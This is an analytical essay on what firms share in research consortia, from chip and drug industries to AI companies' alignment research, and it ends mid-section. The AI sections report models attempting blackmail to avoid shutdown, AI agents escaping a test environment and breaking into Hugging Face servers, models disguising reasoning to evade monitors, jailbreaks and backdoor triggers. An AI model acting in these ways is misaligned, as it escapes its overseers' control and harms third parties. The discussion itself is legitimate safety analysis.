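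A firm with fifty projects would give one worth about 2, so the largest firms give up the least under a rule that every member must contribute one project. If each firm had to give three of its ten projects, those three would be worth 18 on average. If each gave only one, but the consortium knew enough to turn down the firm's two weakest, it would get a project worth about 27.

These figures measure what a member gives up. What the others gain is the project's shared value, which might be quite different. Suppose shared value also runs from 0 to 100 and averages 50:

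| How shared value relates to exclusive value | Average shared value of the project a member gives |
|---|---|
| As one rises, the other falls | 91 |
| Unrelated | 50 |
| Shared value depends half on exclusive value and half on chance | 30 |
| The two are equal | 9 |

Markers of kidney damage, which help every drug company but are worth little as a secret, are close to the case in the top row. The projects that drug companies give up most easily may therefore be among the best ones to share. If a project's value to the other members is unrelated to its value as a secret, the consortium gets projects of average quality, as it would by choosing at random, though each firm probably had another project that would have helped the others more. Letting firms choose what to share harms the consortium when the two values rise together, as they might for a manufacturing method that would raise any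 chipmaker's yield.

### The people who can be spared

Similarly, the engineer who could do the most for a consortium is probably often the one whose employer would miss them most.

The Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* reported in 1991 that SEMATECH's members would not commit their best engineers to the consortium and were spending far more than it was to develop their own manufacturing processes. The newspaper named no source for the claim about the engineers, and government auditors had collected evidence against it.

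GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) reports that SEMATECH wanted engineers in the top 10% to 15% of their field, with five to ten years of relevant experience. Its managers interviewed candidates before accepting them. One member said it screened seven applicants for every one it put forward. The auditors read the personnel files of 20 randomly chosen engineers on loan from members. Sixteen files contained interview ratings, and ten of these showed that at least one interviewer had rated the engineer outstanding. The other six engineers were rated no better than "acceptable", and SEMATECH had accepted five of them in late 1988 or January 1989, when it was growing very quickly.

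By 1992, members' employees made up about 60% of SEMATECH's technical staff. The members' technical executives told GAO that the quality of these employees was high or very high, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the executives were judging people their own companies had sent. SEMATECH had turned away only a handful of applicants by 1989, so the companies did most of the selecting.

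SEMATECH did, however, make it easier for members to send good engineers. It reimbursed their salaries and promised not to hire anyone permanently without the employer's consent. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 engineers who had recently returned to their companies, and 13 considered the experience valuable for their careers. This matters because ambitious engineers will avoid a posting that sets them back, even if their employer wants them to go. Members most likely sent good people but kept the few they depended on most.

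The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, or MCC, had a harder time. Ten American computer and chip companies founded it in 1982, partly in response to a Japanese plan to build computers that would approximate human thought. They intended to lend MCC researchers who would return after several years and explain their ideas to colleagues. But the companies would not part with their best people. Bobby Inman, MCC's first chief executive, recalls in Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* that the researchers they offered were "the ones who could be spared". He kept stalling and rejecting candidates, and eventually hired about 90% of the researchers from outside.

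Cassiman (1998), in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*, gives a somewhat different explanation. MCC wanted people who could do long-term, fairly academic research, and its members may not have employed enough of them. Both explanations could be true, since a company with only a few such people would have been especially reluctant to lend them.

Hiring outsiders worked well at first. By 1986, 46% of MCC's scientists had doctorates, and only 3% of the research staff left each year, compared with about 10% at a typical American company. Cassiman's explanation is that good researchers value freedom and that a consortium can offer more of it than a single firm. When twenty companies own a laboratory, each leaves it to the others to check on the researchers, so nobody interferes much. In his model, this lack of oversight lets the consortium hire better researchers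 than any member could for the same work.

The members began to interfere in 1987, when they put managers of their product divisions in charge of dealing with MCC. These managers wanted results within one to three years. The share of researchers leaving each year rose to 20%, and reached 30% in 1990 after a new chief executive began to run each programme as a separate profit centre. Cassiman takes this as support for the model, but MCC's budget was also under pressure in those years, which may also explain why researchers left.

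Cassiman also expects joint laboratories to become more common as an industry matures, because basic research then leads less directly to products and a firm finds it harder to justify paying for it alone. This differs from the usual argument about rising costs, and suggests that a mature industry will share its most speculative research, the work its product managers are least likely to want.

### Compounds from the shelf

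Drug companies have offered outside scientists their abandoned compounds, which also have little exclusive value but may still be very useful to an academic.

In December 2011 Britain's Medical Research Council and AstraZeneca began offering academics 22 of the company's shelved compounds. The council chose 15 projects the following year and gave them about £7 million. The NIH started a similar programme in the United States in 2012. The companies generally kept their rights to the compounds, so they could still profit if someone found a valuable new use.

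The results so far have been modest. Researchers at Yale tested saracatinib, which AstraZeneca had developed for cancer, on 159 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. In 2019 they reported no significant effect on how the brain used glucose or on patients' symptoms. In a small British trial, researchers gave people with chronic cough a drug that AstraZeneca had developed for acid reflux. Patients coughed about a quarter less on the drug than on a placebo, but the difference could have been due to chance.

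More than 90% of drugs fail in clinical trials, so on average fewer than one of the nine projects that the NIH first approved would have succeeded even with the companies' most promising compounds. Their results therefore don't show that the companies handed over their worst compounds. A better test is whether the compounds were worth more to academics than whatever else the same public money could have bought, and nobody seems to have measured that.

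### Public money for work the companies wanted

Critics of the Innovative Medicines Initiative have complained instead that companies used the partnership for work they wanted very much. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *More private than public* (2020) that European public money followed the drug industry's priorities. The group searched the initiative's project descriptions for each of 25 areas that the World Health Organization had listed as needing research. It found no projects on tobacco use, hearing loss, bleeding after childbirth or conditions of newborn babies, and no mention of nineteen of the twenty neglected tropical diseases.

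The group's strongest evidence comes from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation and the initiative's industry partner. EFPIA had written that large companies would sometimes save a great deal because the projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". But the initiative was supposed to pay for research that would not otherwise have happened.

If the remark is true of most projects, the companies proposed research they would have paid for themselves, rather than work they did not want. This is reassuring about the quality of the research, but it weakens the case for public funding. Companies also have no reason to propose a project on a disease from which they expect no return, because they have to contribute staff and samples to each project. A consortium whose members set the agenda will therefore tend to leave out both the most profitable and the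 least profitable research.

The initiative's executive director told the group that it was "not possible to define the precompetitive space because it changes over time". This fairly describes how companies use the word, but it also suits them, because nobody can then show that a project falls outside the definition. Small companies may suffer as a result, because a topic that a large drug company considers precompetitive can be a small company's main business, as it was for the laboratories that sell diagnostic tests.

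EFPIA's *statement on the Corporate Europe Observatory Report on the Innovative Medicines Initiative* calls the report biased and lists the projects' results, including 69 new drug targets, 35 of them validated, and 136 validated biomarkers. These numbers show that the initiative was productive, but not whether companies would have done the same work without it. EFPIA's earlier *reactive statement to criticism of IMI* (2015) comes closer to addressing that question. It maintains that the initiative's research agenda matched the World Health Organization's list, and notes that companies received no direct funding for their own contributions.

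The initiative's managers also wrote to the campaigners, and after an exchange of letters Corporate Europe Observatory uploaded a new version of the report with a different subtitle for the Ebola section. According to Prescrire (2022), a French publication on medicines, the heads of the initiative considered it "a unique model of collaboration" that had fully played its role for patients.

Both sides have a point about the list. Every disease on an agenda can come from the list while the agenda still leaves out those that mostly affect poor people. But counting search results is a crude method. The group recorded no projects on ischaemic heart disease, for example, although the initiative had three on cardiovascular disease. The initiative also had a large programme on antibiotic resistance, which the group had cited as an example of research that companies neglect because it is unprofitable.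 The campaigners' objection that companies dominated that programme too is about control rather than neglect.

### Leaving suppliers with the cost

Members can also pass unwanted work to companies outside the consortium. Chipmakers did this in the move from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers, when they left equipment makers to pay for most of the development and then postponed buying the machines.

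The suppliers had another reason to complain. A wafer 300 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of one 200 millimetres across, so it holds more than twice as many chips. If a machine can process large wafers as quickly as small ones, a factory that needed 100 machines needs only about 44 to make the same number of chips. Its supplier would have to charge 2.25 times as much per machine to keep its revenue the same, and more than that to recover any of the development cost. Growing demand for chips can make up for this, but the supplier bears the risk that it won't, while the chipmakers make chips at lower cost.

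The chipmakers were right that this work was precompetitive among themselves. But the sharing rule counts only the members' costs and benefits, so a project can look like a very good deal to them when outsiders pay for most of it.

The next step, to 450 millimetres, would again have increased the wafer area 2.25 times. Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced in 2008 that they wanted to start the change by 2012. The equipment makers' trade association, SEMI, objected that the investment carried a high risk and a low return. Many of its members were still trying to recover what they had spent on 300 millimetres. In 2011 the three chipmakers joined IBM and GlobalFoundries in a consortium in Albany, New York, to develop and test the new equipment. This time a chipmaker also paid a supplier directly. Most of the research money that Intel promised ASML in 2012 was for larger wafers.

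ASML paused its work on machines for 450-millimetre wafers in 2013. EUV needed the same engineers and money, and only a few chipmakers were large enough to want the bigger wafers. Other suppliers had little reason to finish their machines if factories would have no lithography equipment to go with them. The Albany consortium wound down a few years later.

Consortium members can shift costs to outsiders only if the outsiders are afraid to refuse. In the 1990s, a supplier that refused to develop a 300-millimetre machine risked losing its customers to a competitor that agreed. By 2013, a chipmaker unhappy with ASML had almost no other supplier for the most advanced machines.

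### Signs of a dumping ground

Outsiders can rarely see how much members gain by keeping a project to themselves, so they need other evidence of whether members are contributing anything good. It is easier to find out whom members send. If a company lends an engineer who was running an important project, it has given up something it could have used. According to the Institute of Medicine, Aidan Power of Pfizer told the July 2010 workshop that drug companies would keep sending their best people to consortia, but a list of those people's names and previous jobs would be more convincing evidence.

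Good staff are not enough. MCC's researchers were talented, but its members ignored much of what they produced. Reports sat unread on members' shelves, and the employees who did read them were often too junior to act on them. One man who was interested in a project could not get the money for a two-day trip from Dallas to Austin. Some companies sent their own researchers to review MCC's work, but they tended to see MCC as a competitor for their budgets. From 1985 to 1988, MCC wrote 70% of its chip-design programs in LISP, a programming language that none of its members ever adopted. Honeywell, one of the founders, said it had spent more than $16 million and got nothing for it.

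In *He Built It, But They Didn't Come*, Werner (1994) blames the distance between the laboratory and the members' product developers. Werner, who was in charge of passing on the results of MCC's chip-design programme, writes that researchers' own interests often determined the goals and that they considered too late who might use the results. The members share the blame, since they were afraid to describe their technical problems in detail where competitors might hear. By 1994 their annual payments had fallen to less than half of the $60 million or more they had paid each year in the late 1980s.

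Some of the unused work was valuable. Katherine Hammer, an MCC researcher, created software that moved data between different databases. None of the companies that had paid for the research wanted to sell the software, so she started her own company, which made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales. A consortium can therefore fail its members even when they haven't used it to offload unwanted work. If outsiders are eager to buy what the members ignore, the problem is more likely to be how the members receive results than what they contributed.

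SEMATECH's members were quicker to use what it gave them. It built its clean room, the dust-free area where a factory makes chips, in 32 weeks instead of the usual two years or so. It gave every member the plans, and more than 200 people came to a workshop on how to build one the same way. Six of the fourteen members planned to copy the technology in their own factories, and SEMATECH said all fourteen would use parts of it.

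The most demanding test is whether members stop doing the same work in-house, because they then have to rely on the consortium. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow looked for signs of this in chipmakers' research budgets from 1971 to 1993. They found that SEMATECH's members spent slightly less on research as a share of their sales, and concluded that the consortium had mainly reduced duplication.

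Flamm and Wang doubt that the data can support this. The effect was only marginally significant, and sharing can also lead members to start new projects of their own, which would hide any saving. SEMATECH's budget was also small compared with total spending on chipmaking technology, which William Spencer, then its chief executive, put at $4 billion to $5 billion across companies, universities and government laboratories. Asking each member which projects it had cancelled would be more informative.

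Members' cancelled projects show that they trust the consortium, but they also weaken the case for government funding, because the members would have paid for at least some of the work themselves. Irwin and Klenow argued that saving companies from duplication does not by itself justify a subsidy. Critics of SEMATECH told the Los Angeles Times that its equipment contracts paid for work the members would have funded anyway. The case for public money is strongest when every member would use the research but none has begun it, as with the Alzheimer's initiative.

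## What AI companies have shared of their alignment research, and how that has changed

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. AI companies share most of their alignment research by publishing it. Each company decides what to share, with no consortium to reject weaker projects. Since 2022, the leading companies have become more secretive about some of this work and more open about the rest.

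### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which makes it good at continuing a document but not at doing what someone asks. The usual remedy began as a joint project between two rivals, OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2017, Paul Christiano of OpenAI and colleagues at both labs published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. People repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a simulated robot, and after about 900 choices the robot had learned to do a backflip.

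OpenAI adapted the method to language. In March 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at the company described the procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*:

1. Contractors write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many other requests, and contractors rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the answers scores that match the rankings.
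3. The first model practises on more requests. Training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. If the contractor preferred the second answer, training raises r₂ and lowers r₁.

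Ouyang and colleagues published the sizes of their datasets, their training settings and the instructions they gave their roughly 40 contractors. People preferred their small model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The final stage of training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, even for their largest model. Anthropic published a similar account a month later and released well over 100,000 of its contractors' comparisons of model answers.

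In November 2022 OpenAI used preference training to make ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million users within two months. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, described the method only in outline. The company withheld details of the data and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying customers in January 2022, before it published the detailed paper, so having a product to sell does not by itself explain why it later stopped describing the method. By March 2023 it also had rivals for those customers. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later. OpenAI could now lose sales to others using the same technology, as power loom owners could once handlooms had gone. Concern about safety may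 have contributed, but OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and hardware secret, so the secrecy was not limited to alignment work.

That July, by contrast, Meta described the preference training of its Llama 2 model at length, though it did not release the million or more comparisons it had collected. Meta was behind OpenAI, gave the model away and earned its money from advertising, so it had less to lose by explaining its methods.

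As of late 2026, the basic method is common knowledge, and anyone can apply it with free software. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should behave, which others are free to reuse. The two companies do not publish the comparisons or reward models behind their main products.

### Hidden reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. Users saw only a summary. OpenAI said it wanted to read the full reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to manipulate the user. This would work only if the model reasoned freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the model to keep its reasoning polite, and OpenAI did not want users to see the unpolished text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding the full reasoning.

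The competitive reason was serious, because a rival can train its own model on the reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed this in January 2025 when it used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 training examples and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models became much better at mathematics. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning in full and released the model for anyone to download.

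| Company | Early reasoning model | What users saw at first | What changed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, September 2024 | A summary | More detailed summaries from February |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | The full reasoning | Summaries from May |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | The full reasoning | No comparable restriction |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | The full reasoning | Summaries of long reasoning from May |

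OpenAI's wish to monitor its models' reasoning is a better reason for leaving the text unpolished than for hiding it. A company can show reasoning that it hasn't polished in training if it accepts some embarrassing passages. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released two open models with their reasoning visible and advised developers not to show it directly to users. Competitors could download those models, so hiding their reasoning would have protected little.

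The companies have been much more willing to share research on monitoring models' reasoning. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations published a joint paper urging developers to keep chains of thought readable. Bowen Baker of OpenAI warned that this readability "may be extremely fragile" (VentureBeat reported), because new training methods could lead models to disguise their reasoning or stop putting it into words. That December Google DeepMind (2025) announced more work on the problem with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and promised the institute access to proprietary models, data and ideas.

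AI companies have also shared some of their mistakes. OpenAI disclosed that the AI systems scoring some of its recent models during training had been able to see the models' chains of thought. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well but no longer shows what it is doing. OpenAI presented evidence that its models could still be monitored. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the independent safety group Redwood Research, mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic had made the same error with several models. Sharing such a mistake gives away no advantage and helps other developers know what to check for. The main drawback is embarrassment, which is smaller when a competitor has done the same thing.

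OpenAI still uses raw reasoning for internal monitoring. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) writes that the company introduced monitoring of everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its chains of thought. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, however, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable", according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). Outsiders who can't read the reasoning have to rely on OpenAI's own measurements or on an evaluator that OpenAI lets in.

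### Tighter publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Current and former staff described a longer approval process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit or results that made its Gemini models look bad. Another person said the company had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rival models. Google DeepMind replied that its changes preserved researchers' ability to publish, and a person close to the company said it routinely released work on security flaws.

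OpenAI's staff had made similar complaints. Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, describing a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems, gave publishing constraints as one reason for leaving that year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

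These accounts come mostly from people unhappy with the rules, but they suggest a motive that the sharing rule leaves out. A company might gain nothing over its rivals by keeping a safety problem secret, but still lose customers by announcing it. This omission is serious for alignment research because much of the work involves looking for faults in the company's own models.

Google DeepMind has not said publicly that it has dropped the embargo. It still publishes a lot of safety research, so the rules seem to hold back only certain papers.

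### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's released models with evaluations it used on its own models. Each relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards, and both published their findings that August. The aim was to find blind spots in each company's internal testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

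Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) for flattery, help with misuse, attempts to escape oversight and similar behaviour. Overall, the reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to cooperate with simulated requests for help with tasks such as drug synthesis and biological weapons. All the models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator who was going to shut them down when the scenario gave them a strong incentive and an easy opportunity.

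OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at following the developer's instructions over conflicting user requests. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. On factual questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and gave more wrong answers.

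Neither company had to reveal how it trained its models, and anyone could already pay to use them, so neither gave up much that was exclusive to it. Each did risk having its main competitor publish unflattering results about it. Both had mixed results, which probably made publication easier.

The companies remained rivals throughout. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, notes that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged misuse. Anthropic objected to uses that might help OpenAI build competing products, but said it would continue to allow safety testing. Both uses involve technically the same access, so Anthropic distinguished them by what OpenAI intended to do with the answers.

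### Tools that anyone can use

Companies have also released software for examining models. Some of it is for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the long list of numbers that represents a model's activity at one moment into a small number of "features". Many of these correspond to ideas a person can recognise, such as a place or a type of programming error.

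In June 2024 OpenAI reported finding 16 million features in GPT-4. It released its code and the autoencoders it had trained on GPT-2, a downloadable model from 2019, but withheld the ones for GPT-4. The next month Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. In May 2025 Anthropic released tools for tracing how features inside an open model combine to produce an answer.

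This arrangement lets outsiders improve the methods while the companies keep the internals of their best models private. Academics and small groups do much of the work for free, and a company can apply their findings to models those researchers will never see. But a method that works on a small open model may fail on a much larger one, and only the companies can check whether it does.

Evaluation tools are easier to share because they don't need access to a model's internals. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the users and software that a second model interacts with, and a third scores the conversation for signs of bad behaviour. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. As with the drug companies' kidney markers, the test is more useful to its maker once others have used it. But models may learn to recognise a public test, so companies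 have good reason to keep some scenarios secret.

### Private exchanges and distillation

Four AI companies set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to exchange information that is too dangerous to publish but useful to competitors. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement that all the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access; and worrying capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The forum had already arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

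Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures by February 2026, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum does not describe any particular exchange, so it is hard to judge how much difference the exchanges made. Its director, Meserole (2026), writes in *The AI Security Landscape* that the forum has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. This is very little for companies as large as its members.

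A company loses little by warning competitors about a jailbreak. The same trick often works on several companies' models, and a public disaster involving any of them could bring regulation for all. The members have done much less to stop competitors from distilling their models. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the forum to detect Chinese distillation attempts. Two months later, Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that the members had still not talked about how to respond, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

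Both accounts could be accurate if the companies exchanged some warning signs but did not plan a response. Even so, they had done little about a problem they considered urgent. Meserole testified that foreign developers used to take 12 to 18 months to match American models and now took about four to six, partly because of distillation, he thought. Just Security cites a think tank's list of information the companies could usefully exchange, including signs of suspicious accounts, the networks those accounts connect from and coded versions of their prompts.

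Meserole blamed antitrust fears. Another possible reason is that sharing this information reveals more about a company's business than sharing a jailbreak does. To explain which accounts look suspicious, a company may have to tell competitors how its customers normally behave and how it catches those who break its rules. Clearer law would help with the antitrust fears but not with the risk of revealing this to competitors.

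### A standards body

In September 2026 the three largest developers went further. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that OpenAI would work with other companies on standards "with or without government support". On 15 September he said that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and that they needed no antitrust waiver to do so. By his account, this work must have begun before Amodei's essay of 12 September. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not commented when Claims Journal published *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

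The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the companies were considering a body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. They hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese summary of that article, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting accidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises, and certify auditors. Possible scientific advisers included Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on human preferences.

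The companies would agree on how to test and report without having to exchange research results, and each could still keep its methods for passing the tests private. But standards can favour the companies that write them. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face assessment at first, but some people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors with no say in its rules.

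The companies seem to have acted because of outside pressure. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The White House had considered a joint regulator with industry, but dropped the idea for the time being after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. It told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Keeping alignment research private had not obviously become less valuable over the summer, but appearing to do nothing had become riskier.

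### Three dismissals

OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

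The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

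OpenAI has not said what information it means, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers gave away commercial secrets, embarrassing facts about safety or something harmless. METR does not sell AI models, so sharing information with it doesn't weaken OpenAI's competitive position unless the information reaches a competitor, but it can reduce OpenAI's control over what the public learns. Balesni's work did involve competitors, though on a subject that OpenAI had publicly encouraged them to study together. He and Korbak led the July 2025 paper on chains of thought before they joined the company.

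A safety researcher may find it hard to tell what counts as a secret, because a description of a model's behaviour that warns an evaluator of a problem can also help a rival. The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged others from speaking freely. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, since colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong will probably avoid sharing even what is allowed.

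The case also shows that a company's general openness is a poor guide to its particular decisions. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers.

### Research that becomes a working safeguard

In July 2025, researchers from rival companies wrote together about how to monitor a model's reasoning. By September 2026, OpenAI was applying the idea to everything Astra did. Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent place to start on industry standards and writes that OpenAI is developing a monitoring framework that covers the company's internal use of its models.

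OpenAI now has more reason to keep the details of its monitors secret. Someone who knows what a monitor detects can try to evade it, and another developer could copy a good one. A monitor that let OpenAI safely release a model that competitors had to hold back would be very valuable. But the company also has reasons to publish. Outsiders can find faults in an unreliable method, and there is little sign so far that customers choose a model because of how its developer monitors it.

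Preference training was in a similar position in early 2022, when OpenAI had put it into a product and still published the instructions.

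## Deciding which alignment work counts as precompetitive

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Gastfriend and Lee finished a study of drug consortia for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. They were looking for lessons for people who worried about AI. They concluded that AI safety research could be seen as "a public good for the industry", like the basic biology that all drug companies build on. Companies would have a selfish reason to take part, because pooling money and staff would cost each of them less than doing the research alone.

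Gastfriend and Lee wanted safety research to be an "IP-free zone", where nobody owns the results. If companies would not accept that, the joint initiative could own the intellectual property and license it to members, so that rivals would not have to negotiate with each other. They also recommended considering prizes instead of grants. Membership need not be expensive. Seven companies paid $250,000 each to join the Massachusetts Neuroscience Consortium. It could keep its fees low because academic laboratories did much of the work.

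Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can stop others from using it. An alignment method always meets the first condition, but it meets the second only once it is published, because a company can keep an unpublished method secret. Safety research becomes a public good when companies share it, so calling it one doesn't explain why they would. In 2015 this hardly mattered, because no company was selling a product that depended on alignment.

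A draft study from early 2024 rated how much harm might come from collaborating on each of nine safety practices. It rated risk assessments, outside audits and background checks on staff low, and alignment techniques high because they are hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. The study's text puts incident reports among the low-risk practices, but its table rates them high because a report might alert competitors to something they did not know a model could do. Both ratings are reasonable, since one incident might involve a stolen password and another an agent solving a problem that everyone thought was beyond it. Incident reports are too broad a category to classify, and so is alignment research.

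### Five tests

To classify a particular result, one can ask five questions:

1. Exclusive value: how much would a company gain from being the only one to have it?
2. Shared value: how much would it help if every developer had it?
3. Capability spillover: would it also make a competitor's model more capable or more saleable?
4. Danger: could someone use it to do harm if the company published it?
5. Restraint: would sharing it require the companies to promise to hold something back?

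Strictly speaking, only a result's exclusive value determines whether it is precompetitive. Its shared value determines whether sharing it is worth the effort. Danger affects who should receive the result, because companies can share it among themselves without publishing it. Capability spillover matters to the company because sharing may improve a competitor's product, and it matters to anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. Restraint is a legal question, because an agreement to hold back can be an output restriction no matter how early the research is.

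Evaluations meet most of these criteria, since a company gains little from being the only one with a good evaluation. Sharing the exact questions requires more care, because some contain dangerous knowledge and models can learn the answers to public ones. Companies can publish how an evaluation works and exchange the questions privately.

Incident reports can have very high shared value. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) trained open models of five sizes to misbehave whenever they saw a hidden trigger. Retraining that used the known trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples. General safety training without the trigger failed at four of the five sizes. A developer that learns exactly how a competitor's model failed has a similar advantage over one that knows only that something went wrong. The company reporting the incident gives up little technology, but it may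 lose customers.

Whether interpretability tools count as precompetitive depends on what they lead to. Few customers choose a model because its developer can explain what happens inside it, so for now a developer gains little by keeping the tools to itself. But a tool that helps explain why a model fails might also help developers train a better one. The 2025 essay *On closed-door AI safety research* gives this as a legitimate reason to withhold some interpretability work.

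The classification of preference training has changed over time. Its inventors in 2017 could hardly have foreseen how much it would improve chatbots. By March 2022, OpenAI's own results clearly showed the capability spillover. Someone applying the five tests that month would probably have expected OpenAI to stop explaining the method once it had competitors. The basic method is precompetitive again now that every serious developer has it, but the preference data and reward models behind each company's main product are not.

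Misuse safeguards include warnings and filters. A company gains little by keeping a warning about a jailbreak to itself, but publishing the jailbreak before companies have fixed the weakness would help attackers. A filter that stops dangerous requests with fewer mistakes, by contrast, gives a company a better product to sell, because customers notice when a model refuses a harmless request and can easily find out whether a competitor's model will answer it.

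Research on monitoring a model's reasoning is mostly precompetitive, as the joint paper of July 2025 suggests. Its main recommendation, however, raises the question of restraint. Each company can decide on its own to avoid training methods that make reasoning unreadable. But if the companies promise each other to avoid them, and one of those methods would have made models cheaper or better, they have agreed not to improve their products in that way, though the promise might still be very good for safety.

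The table applies the tests as of late 2026:

| Work | Precompetitive? | Main reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Yes | Scores mean more when others use the same test | Date: a law could make passing a condition of sale |
| Exact test questions | Yes, among developers | Models can learn public tests | Date: developers can publish questions they no longer use |
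| Incident reports | Mostly | Others can prevent the same failure | Company: only the one reporting is embarrassed |
| Interpretability tools | Yes | Little revenue depends on them | Date: they may lead to better training or working monitors |
| Basic preference training | Yes | Everyone already has it | Date: the answer was different in 2023 |
| Preference data and reward models | No | They directly improve the product | Company: one that gives its model away loses less |
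| Warnings about jailbreaks | Yes, among developers | The same trick often works on several models | Date: publication is safer after a fix |
| Working misuse filters | Usually not | Customers notice mistaken refusals | Company: a filter matters less to one with few customers |
| Research on readable reasoning | Yes | All developers benefit from knowing when they can trust it | Date: a promise to avoid certain training methods would need legal advice |
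| Working reasoning monitors | Unclear | They may let a company release a model sooner | Company and date: it depends on who has a good one |

### The argument from shared reputation

If the drug companies' experience is any guide, competitors will share safety work when they all suffer from the same failures. For AI, the argument runs as follows:

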